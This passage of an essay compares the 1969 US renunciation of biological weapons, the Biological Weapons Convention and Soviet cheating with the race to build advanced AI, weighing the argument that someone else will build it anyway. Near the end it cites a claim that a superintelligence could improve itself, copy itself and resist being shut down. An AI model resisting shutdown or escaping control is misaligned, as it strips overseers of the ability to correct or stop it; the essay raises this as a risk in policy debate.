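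Stanciuc sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone. She contrasts Coxon, who decided that this reasoning didn't justify staying in his job, with Hubinger, who decided that it did. But the two men also had different jobs, so both decisions can be reasonable on the same estimate of the risk. Hubinger can argue that his research reduces the danger from models that Anthropic would build with or without him. Coxon's work helped to build them, so he could defend staying only if he trusted the company's whole strategy, which he didn't.

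Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself. Anthropic can presumably hire another pretraining researcher, so the direct effect was small, as it would have been for George. The side effects were much larger. Within about a day, his post had over 115 million views, according to Axios, and two senior colleagues had publicly confirmed parts of it. Glover had said that most people's refusals would go unnoticed, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but Coxon was almost unknown until he refused.

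He asked other laboratory researchers whether they should keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Researchers can call for different conditions without resigning. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

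## How were biological and chemical weapons banned, and did rivals obey?

When Bernard Williams published the story of George in 1973, the United States had already given up biological weapons, which were half of the work of George's laboratory. President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the country would renounce them and destroy its stocks. He did this unilaterally, without a promise from any rival to do the same. The treaty banning biological weapons came more than two years later. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

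### A programme that worked

The American biological weapons programme began during the Second World War, with its main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s the Army had weapons based on anthrax, tularemia (rabbit fever), Q fever and several other diseases. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, aircraft sprayed live germs upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In American cities, testers used harmless stand-ins to learn how a cloud of germs would spread. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, quoted in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), describes how they dropped light bulbs full of simulated agent in the New York subway and sprayed it from briefcases at Washington's National Airport.

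Tularemia was the disease the Army understood best. Seventh-day Adventists, who wanted to serve but would not kill, volunteered to be infected, and doctors cured them with antibiotics as soon as symptoms appeared. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who did most to turn the government against these weapons, describes the trials in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. By infecting hundreds of volunteers, the Army learned how large a dose causes illness, and could then calculate how many aircraft it would need to attack Moscow. Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

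The armed forces still had little use for biological weapons. The developers at Fort Detrick belonged to a branch of the Army that invents weapons and then has to persuade one of the services to buy them. In the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), Meselson recalls that the Air Force disliked weapons whose effects nobody could calculate, the Army feared for its own soldiers and thought germs dishonourable, and the Navy needed to keep its ships clean. As far as he knows, the Air Force didn't even buy tularemia, for which the dose was known. He also noticed that officers in this field rarely rose above colonel.

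Meselson was the programme's leading opponent and was looking back over half a century. But if he is even roughly right, very few generals had careers or war plans that depended on biological weapons.

### Cheap weapons help the weak

In the summer of 1963 the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Meselson to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He told his boss he knew nothing about them and asked to look into chemical and biological weapons instead. On a tour of Fort Detrick he came to a seven-storey building with fake windows, which his guide said held a 10,000-gallon tank for growing anthrax. When Meselson asked why the United States wanted anthrax, the guide said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

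Meselson thought the low price was the best reason to stop. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons, so a weapon that killed as many people for a fraction of the cost would add little to American power and a great deal to everyone else's. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he said to Statecraft. He thought it foolish for the richest country to pioneer such a weapon, since others could follow.

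A government that accepts this argument should want to stop even if its main rival carries on, because the danger comes from the many weaker states that might copy the work. The argument doesn't address the Soviet threat, so Nixon needed another reason to feel safe from the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons and could build germ weapons without American help.

Meselson also had more personal motives. He hated to see his own science put to this use, and he feared a covert war in which one country attacks another's crops or people for years and no armistice ever ends it. He planned his campaign as he would have planned an experiment. Only the president could stop the programme, so Meselson tried to change the advice a president would hear. He talked to senior officials, learned enough about the spread of airborne germs to beat the programme's defenders in public debate, and took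 his case to science reporters around the country. He also wanted a treaty, because the United States could hardly tell other countries to stop while making the weapons itself.

### The review of 1969

Meselson's chance came when Nixon appointed Henry Kissinger as national security adviser. Meselson and Kissinger had been neighbours at Harvard. When they ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and told Meselson it had made a big impression.

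By then the government had political reasons to act. Opponents of the Vietnam War were criticizing the use of tear gas and herbicides there, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve-gas trial. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked Kissinger for a review because he expected the criticism to grow, and Kissinger ordered one four weeks later.

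Time's *Banning the Germs*, written days after the decision, reports that Nixon rebuffed the Pentagon, which had insisted that the United States needed these weapons to match what the Soviets could do. The declassified papers that Wampler collected show a more divided Pentagon. A State Department memorandum of 17 November records that Laird himself wanted to keep only defensive research and enough testing to guard against technological surprise. Nixon's science advisers had already recommended giving up the weapons and destroying the stocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, were more reluctant, but Meselson thought they disliked the precedent of giving up anything.

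The National Security Council met on 18 November. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the papers for the meeting include a briefing on Soviet chemical and biological warfare by Richard Helms, the director of the CIA. The council therefore had information about the rival's programme. Most of the discussion was about chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides, which suggests that few people in the room still wanted to defend biological weapons.

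A week later Nixon gave up biological weapons, even for retaliation, and limited American research on them to defence. In his spoken remarks he said that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". For chemical weapons, he promised only not to use them first. His formal order, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare", so that each programme could have its own policy. In his written statement, Nixon (1969) also supported the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

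Nixon was blunter with Safire, the speechwriter who drafted the renunciation. In *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored* (1995), Safire recalled Nixon saying that the country would never use the germs, so they were no good as a deterrent. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," he added. Nuclear weapons were the other reason the United States could stop alone, because it could rely on them to deter a germ attack. A country without them could not have reasoned the same way.

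### Toxins, and a secret stock

At the press briefing on the decision, a reporter asked about toxins, the poisons that living things make, and Kissinger had to ask what they were. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another toxin that makes people violently ill. Officials disagreed about whether the renunciation covered toxins, since chemists might one day make them without bacteria. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were made. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would prohibit toxins from living organisms but allow the same substances if chemists made them in a laboratory.

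Nixon settled the question in February 1970 by renouncing toxins of every origin. Meselson had argued in a paper that an army could not sensibly distinguish two identical poisons by their origin. He also borrowed a newspaper editorial's question about how a president could renounce one horror only to embrace botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that only this passage, about the president's credibility, had mattered to Nixon.

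Over the next three years the Army destroyed its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. But in 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of the president's order. Wampler also lists 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox. These quantities were far too small for a war, but they showed that a president could not be sure even his own officials had obeyed.

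### What the treaty bans

In 1968, Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union objected because it wanted one treaty covering both. It dropped its objection in March 1971, sixteen months after the United States renounced its offensive biological weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

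Nixon praised the treaty at the signing ceremony but mocked it in private. David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), quotes a White House tape on which Nixon calls it "that jackass treaty". The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), a log of Nixon's talk with Kissinger on the day of the signing, lists a few remarks about the ceremony among much longer exchanges about Vietnam and the coming Moscow summit. The Senate approved the treaty only after Nixon had resigned. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Gerald Ford signed the ratifications of the treaty and the Geneva Protocol on 22 January 1975.

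Under Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The same promise covers any weapon or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The article applies to toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it does not make the distinction Kissinger had proposed.

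This is the general purpose criterion, which bans agents by their intended purpose and quantity rather than by a fixed list. The wording came from the British draft. A similar idea had appeared in the 1954 agreements under which West Germany gave up such weapons. Those agreements exempted the amounts of a poisonous chemical that a country needed for peaceful civilian purposes. Under this rule, a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify filling a warehouse with it.

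The treaty covers all the organisms that genetic engineers would later create, even though negotiators could not have listed them. But this means somebody has to judge what a laboratory is for. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, says that disputes about the treaty have become arguments over interpretation, because the same gene-editing platform could be used for peaceful research or to prepare for a weapon.

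The BWC has no inspectors because neither superpower badly wanted them. The Soviet Union still refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. American and British officials doubted that inspections would work, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and its staff can clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. The United States had also already given up its biological weapons, so it had little to lose by accepting an unverified promise. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States each had a veto there.

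Even so, Meselson thinks an unverified treaty is worth having. He got his reason from a Soviet diplomat, later a CWC negotiator, who asked him to imagine a committee deciding whether to start a secret weapons programme. The soldiers are in favour, and nobody expects inspectors. Then someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen to the country's other negotiations if the secret gets out. If there is a treaty, that official can cite it, and discovery of the programme would prove that the head of state had lied.

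### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the two years after signing the BWC, it enlarged the programme and created Biopreparat, an organisation that made some civilian drugs and vaccines and presented that as its whole purpose. Biopreparat's institutes worked for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own laboratories. Estimates of the programme's total workforce run as high as 65,000. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put its staff at more than 30,000.

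In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek describes weapons based on anthrax, plague, tularemia and smallpox. He says the military kept 20 tonnes of smallpox virus ready around the time the disease was eradicated, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. Scientists also bred strains of plague that resisted antibiotics. Other specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims, especially those about combining viruses, but the size of the programme is not in serious dispute. American experts later saw the fermenters at Stepnogorsk, and the United States paid to dismantle them.

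The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when people in the city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the secret police took away the hospital records. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, and in 1980 Washington asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviets repeated the story about the meat, and the Americans had no means under the BWC of checking it. In the 1980s Meselson himself thought the Soviet account was plausible.

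Meselson changed his mind when he was finally able to investigate in 1992. He, Guillemin and several colleagues went to the city, interviewed the victims' families, and mapped where each person had been in the days before the outbreak. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the police. The team's map, published in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line for some 50 kilometres. The wind had blown in exactly that direction on 2 April, and no pattern of meat sales could explain where the cases occurred.

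Without inspectors, outsiders also had trouble recognising false accusations. In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviets of supplying a toxin that fell on villages in Laos and Cambodia as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen in the droppings of wild bees. Within three years the United States had made one true accusation and one that was probably wrong, and Moscow had denied both.

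Western governments learned the programme's size only when people left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the programme had continued after 1972 and told a newspaper that military work had caused the deaths.

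Yeltsin ordered an end to the work, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to exchange visits. The visits stopped within a few years, before any foreigner had seen the main military laboratories. American governments have since concluded in their yearly reports on treaty compliance that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

### Why did it cheat?

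Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the programme continued in secret. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that visited Fort Detrick and three other American sites, where he found cancer researchers and derelict buildings. The visit convinced him that the United States had told the truth. The officers who travelled with him still wanted to report evidence of a weapons programme, and he soon resigned.

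Several things the Americans did encouraged this suspicion. According to Wampler, the retired general J. H. Rothschild claimed in 1964 that the United States could halt a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union. Nixon's order also allowed work on offensive methods where the defence required it, and much of that work was secret. Wampler thinks the discovery of the CIA's stock probably gave the Soviets another important motive. The discovery could have helped to keep the Soviet programme going, but it can't explain why the programme grew, because Moscow had already founded Biopreparat when the Senate revealed the stock in 1975.

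American deception is a stronger candidate because it came earlier. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to tell Soviet military intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its germ-weapons programme. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) describes a related operation in which an American sergeant posing as a Soviet spy handed over thousands of pages of documents, some of them meant to get Soviet chemists to pursue a nerve gas that did not work. The aim was to make the Soviets waste money. If the Soviets believed the story about germ weapons, they would have thought the United States was only pretending to give them up, when it really had.

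*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest history of the subject and examines these operations at length. How much the operations influenced Soviet leaders is still uncertain, because the Russian military archives that might contain the leaders' reasons remain closed. The Soviets also had other motives. Their biologists had fallen far behind the West because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership to pay for modern molecular biology by promising new weapons. The military and its laboratories also had budgets to protect, and cheating looked safe because nobody would inspect them.

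If the leaders cheated mainly because they thought the Americans were cheating, they were in a trust dilemma, and an exchange of visits in 1973 might have averted a great deal of danger. If they wanted an advantage whatever the Americans did, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a real risk of exposure and punishment could have stopped them. The visit did not change the minds of Alibek's travelling companions, which supports the second explanation, at least for the army. But by 1991 they had spent their careers in the programme, and they may have been harder to persuade than the leaders of 1972.

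The foreign-ministry official in the diplomat's story seems to have had little influence in Moscow. The military kept most Soviet diplomats ignorant of the programme, so the people who would have had to explain the lie had no part in decisions about the programme.

### Did American security suffer?

Nixon's decision seemed to leave the United States vulnerable. From the early 1970s it had no germ weapons, while the Soviet Union was making new ones, some of which, according to Alibek, were meant for missiles aimed at American cities. The United States did not know about most of this and had few vaccines or drugs to protect against the new weapons.

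Yet the Soviet Union never used the weapons against the United States, and it is hard to see what an American stockpile would have added to deterrence. Nixon's threat of nuclear retaliation remained in force. Both countries had germ weapons for 25 years before 1969, and the American ones had not led the Soviets to give up theirs. Officers had not planned to rely on germ weapons because they could not calculate the effects.

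In a second case, Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin at the end of 1990, when it had signed the BWC but not ratified it. It did not use them in the Gulf War. The United States had warned Saddam Hussein of terrible retaliation, but nobody can prove that the warning stopped him.

The Soviet programme caused its most serious problems after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thousands of people who knew how to make these weapons lost their pay, and Western governments spent heavily to keep them from working for others. In 2001, Wampler judged the programme's legacy to be at least as great a problem as control of Russia's nuclear weapons. The United States would have faced that problem even if it had kept its own programme.

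America's own laboratories were a danger too. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI blamed a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before he could be tried. If the investigators were right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from the country's own research. A much larger programme, with stocks of finished weapons and more people with access to them, would have given such a person more opportunities.

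So there is little sign that stopping first made the United States less safe, though its safety came from its nuclear weapons rather than from the Soviet Union keeping its word.

### Chemical weapons

Governments took much longer to give up chemical weapons, which armies had used on a huge scale. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the Allies soon used gas too, and by 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let countries go on making and storing them. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in effect the protocol banned only first use, and each side obeyed it only while it feared the other's stock.

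Well-armed enemies generally kept that promise with each other, but countries often broke it when the victim could not retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, but the great powers did not use it against each other on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons in Halabja.

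Meselson wanted the United States to give up biological weapons at once, but he told the Future of Life Institute that it needed to keep its chemical weapons until a treaty with inspections made Soviet disarmament reasonably certain. He reasoned that soldiers under a gas attack have to fight in masks and heavy suits, which slows them down. If only one army has gas, it can slow the other whenever it likes while its own troops move freely. The United States even began making new nerve-gas shells in 1987.

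The CWC, which governments signed in 1993, provided those inspections. It adopts the general purpose criterion and adds lists of chemicals that members must declare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to watch members destroy their weapons and to visit chemical factories. A member can also demand an inspection of another member's site at short notice, though none ever has. Chemical companies, which wanted to repair their public image, helped write the rules. Monsanto and DuPont each lent an employee to work out what inspectors could see and sample without learning trade secrets.

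Just before the treaty took effect, only three countries publicly acknowledged having chemical weapons, according to Foreign Policy in Focus. Russia had 40,000 tons of agents, the United States 31,000 and Iraq several hundred. Other governments declared stocks after they joined. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017. In July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. That completed the destruction of all the stocks members had declared, which totaled more than 72,000 tonnes.

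Declared stockpiles leave out whatever a country hides. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid others. International investigators later concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017 and in 2018 dropped chlorine on the town of Douma, where 43 people died. No treaty could ban chlorine outright, because industry uses it, but under the general purpose criterion it became a weapon when the air force put it in a bomb. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let in inspectors, who had more than a hundred suspected sites to examine.

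Russia had also kept some chemical weapons back. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its stock, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the discarded bottle of poison. In 2020 another Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, and Russia denies both attacks. OPCW members added Novichoks to the treaty's lists in 2019, although the general purpose criterion already covered them.

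Inspectors could watch the superpowers burn tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve gas, but they could not find a few grams in a perfume bottle. Meselson argues that they don't need to find every hidden weapon, as long as cheats fear being caught and heavily punished. Investigators did find evidence in Syria and Salisbury, but Russia could use its UN Security Council veto to protect its ally Syria and itself from punishment.

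### The biological treaty today

In 1995, BWC members began formal negotiations on a protocol to add inspections to their treaty. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks ended in disarray after nearly seven years, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *A Costly US Mistake on Germ Weapons*. The administration said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defensive research and business secrets. The Pentagon wanted limits on inspections of its biodefence sites, according to Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping*, and drug and biotech companies were among the protocol's most powerful opponents.

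Meselson doubts that drug companies needed to object. After the collapse, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that Merck would have welcomed inspectors. A drug's price depends on research, trials and marketing, so a visitor to the factory would learn little worth stealing. Vagelos did object to inspections of research laboratories, where inspectors would most want to look for a new weapon. By Meselson's account, the industry's association had never asked Vagelos for his view. The contrast with Monsanto and DuPont suggests that the negotiators might have found more support if they had asked, though one former chief executive can't speak for an industry.

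Since then the treaty has relied mainly on voluntary annual reports, in which members are supposed to describe their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, found that only 60 of the 189 members had reported every year since 2020, and that 35 had never reported. They attribute most of the gaps to overstretched ministries rather than political resistance. Only Russia has used the complaint procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the Security Council turned down its request for an investigation.

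In 2022 members also set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, reopening discussion of verification after two decades. Progress has been slow. At its seventh session, in December 2025, the group produced draft reports that recommended creating another group to work on compliance and verification. Members scheduled four meetings for 2026.

The United States had changed its tone by September 2025, when Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead a campaign to enforce the BWC using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that, without anyone entering a laboratory, such a system could compare members' reports across languages and years and check them against budgets, patents, purchases and scientific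 papers. An analyst would look more closely if a laboratory's orders suddenly rose or its publications suddenly fell. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar silence in 1942. American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, so he guessed that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

An AI system would still depend on what governments choose to release. The treaty's support office counted reports from 113 members in 2025, and 74 of those members restricted access to theirs. The public can therefore read reports from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership, and a system trained on these would scrutinize the most open states most closely. Governments would also want to know who runs the system, and many would distrust one owned by the US government or an American company. Giordano adds that a violator could adapt the same algorithms to learn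 how to avoid detection.

Smith and colleagues describe such proposals as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. Even a system that worked perfectly would only raise suspicion. Someone would have to visit the laboratory to confirm or dismiss it, and the BWC doesn't require members to allow such visits.

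## What does the biological weapons comparison prove against inevitability?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. People who want to restrain AI still cite the ban as a precedent. Some cite it to show that a country can give up a technology it knows how to build, and others to show that "someone else will" is a poor excuse for making something terrible. AI researchers have also pointed to biologists as an example of a profession that refuses to make weapons.

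### Joy's example and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the comparison in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy (2000) was afraid of genetic engineering, of nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, and of robotics, which he thought might produce machines as intelligent as people by 2030. He worried that all three might create things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. He considered building defences but thought they would be just as dangerous, so he argued for relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

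Joy's evidence that people could do this was the American decision of 1969, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment". He stressed that the United States had acted alone and without preconditions. His explanation, close to Meselson's argument about cheap weapons, was that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy whatever the Americans developed. He did not mention in this passage that the Soviet Union had continued its program, although Alibek had described it in a memoir published the year before.

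Joy knew the comparison had weaknesses. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He thought that checking compliance would require a system like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", along with new protection for trade secrets and scientists brave enough to report violations. But that system did not exist. Diplomats were still drafting the inspection protocol, which the Bush administration would reject a year later. The Register (2000), a technology news site, wrote that the idea did not seem very practical.

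The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and did not dispute them. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, rejected giving up whole fields. He called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons. He argued that a country that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide", and that the work would continue underground, leaving the expertise only to terrorists and other irresponsible people. This is an early version of the claim that it is better for careful people to build a dangerous technology.

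Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment.

The ban on biological weapons is closer to Kurzweil's proposal than to Joy's. Nixon gave up the weapons but kept microbiology, vaccine research and defensive work on the same germs, so the United States did not give up a field of knowledge. The precedent therefore supports prohibiting superintelligence while allowing other AI better than it supports stopping AI research altogether.

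Kurzweil's prediction about underground work was half right. The Soviet programme continued in secret, but a government ran it, and terrorists gained no monopoly. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody.

### Does one counterexample refute inevitability?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has done much to bring the comparison into the debate about AI. His institute organised a 2015 open letter that used it, and in 2019 he took part in the institute's interview with Meselson. He has also described a camp within the AI safety community that argues superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. He answered in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that "there's no better guarantee of failure than not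 even trying".

Other campaigners make the same point using other bans. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cites chemical weapons as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology. An opinion piece in The Guardian says that "no technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI".

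If inevitability is supposed to be a law that people always build any feasible technology that gives them power, one exception refutes it. The United States had working germ weapons and destroyed them, even though it had no way to enforce restraint on anyone else. Amodei cites the lack of such enforcement as a reason why stopping AI is untenable.

But most people who say that AI is coming anyway are making a forecast about one technology. The biological weapons ban hardly affects that forecast, because a single example of restraint doesn't show how often restraint succeeds.

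The history of biological weapons provides a case in which "someone else will" was true and was still not a good reason to build. An official who warned Nixon in 1969 that Moscow would go on making germ weapons whatever he did would have been right, and the Soviet programme became larger than the American one had ever been. But there is little sign that stopping made the United States less safe, and other countries could not copy weapons that American scientists never developed. This case is more useful to critics of the AI race than the claim that no technology is inevitable, because it would matter even if China never agreed to stop.

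Defenders of the ban can add that no country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, though the treaty may not deserve much of the credit. James Lewis, a technology specialist at the think tank CEPA, writes in its *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that such weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. One reason an enormous violation of the treaty did not end in catastrophe is that the violator had no good use for the weapons it had made.

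Unlike a stockpiled weapon, a superintelligence built in secret might act on its own. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", since it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He thinks a superintelligence could do all three. If he is right, one cheating country could cause a catastrophe just by building one, without deciding to attack anybody. Other countries' restraint would then protect them less than American restraint on biological weapons protected the United States.

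Browne draws the more hopeful conclusion from the same danger that no state has an interest in anyone building such a thing. Tegmark likewise calls the AI race a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but that both sides lose this race if either crosses the finish line. A government that believed him would have Joy's reason to stop, since it would be creating a threat to itself, and it would still want to stop everyone else.

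That may be why few campaigners ask governments to do what Nixon did. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that "no player can pause alone". Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence at home. But in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), he says any American ban must come with a policy to prevent and deter development elsewhere. He proposes agreements between countries, backed by the West's control over advanced chips, and a coalition of strong states instead of a global regulator. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the site for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further, saying that military force may be necessary against a country that continues development.

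Miotti doesn't cite biological weapons in his article, but his plan shows how far beyond that precedent a ban on superintelligence would have to go. Nixon's decision bound only the United States. The treaty that followed bound other countries too, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, the one that mattered most. Neither is good evidence that a coalition could stop a determined rival.

### Would anyone accept the excuse for plague?

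Suppose the head of a biotechnology company announced that it was breeding antibiotic-resistant plague, and justified this by saying that other companies were doing the same and theirs would be worse. Hardly anybody would think this made the work acceptable, even if it were true. Bernard Williams expected many readers to feel something similar about George's job.

The example shows that an act doesn't become permissible just because someone else would do it anyway. If it did, the company would be permitted to breed its plague. Unlike the argument from the history of the ban, this one doesn't depend on whether anyone gave up such weapons or on what the Soviet Union did. It refutes the simplest form of the excuse, whether an AI company or an engineer offers it.

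AI developers usually also claim that they are safer than their rivals and that their products do a great deal of good. The imaginary company's claim to be safer sounds absurd because plague bred as a weapon has no good use, and because a more careful producer would do nothing to stop the others. Neither reason obviously applies to AI, so the developers' two claims need separate arguments.

Tegmark offered a better test of the safety claim in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write America's AI Action Plan. In the host's transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark tells Ball that he would trust him with a hydrogen bomb, but that the law rightly doesn't let him buy one. Tegmark also can't start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be, because even one mistake would be unacceptable and he could never pay for the damage.

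He also compared AI that improves AI with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a germ deadlier or more contagious to study it. Biologists need a special laboratory and advance approval to do the most dangerous work. Tegmark complained that the United States then had no binding rules of this kind for AI.

Governments allow some people to build nuclear weapons and some laboratories to handle lethal viruses, but scientists can't grant themselves permission, however careful they are. Jacob Coxon made much the same objection when he left Anthropic. If an AI company is right that it is the safest builder, it should be able to convince someone who has no stake in its success.

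The treaty also accepts a limited version of "someone else will". It lets members keep small amounts of dangerous germs for protective purposes, and the fear that another country might use such germs is a good reason to develop a vaccine. Anthropic's argument that it has to study powerful models to learn how to make them safe is partly justified for the same reason. But a defensive laboratory is supposed to keep only as much anthrax as its research requires. Anthropic sells its models and uses the revenue to develop more powerful ones, which a defensive laboratory doesn't do with anthrax. The comparison therefore allows for safety research on dangerous models, but it casts doubt on how much of a frontier company's work the safety argument can justify.

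The benefits of AI are a harder problem for the comparison with biological weapons. Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell millions of people with cancer that scientists were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. It would be fair to ask the same question of anyone who wanted to ban all AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence "if it just kills everyone". Tegmark separates superintelligence from AI tools that people can control, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He would keep building the tools, and would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three.

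If that separation is possible, the moral comparison is a strong argument against building a superintelligence that nobody can control, but a weak one against building a model that helps a doctor read scans. Many systems that companies build fall between the two.

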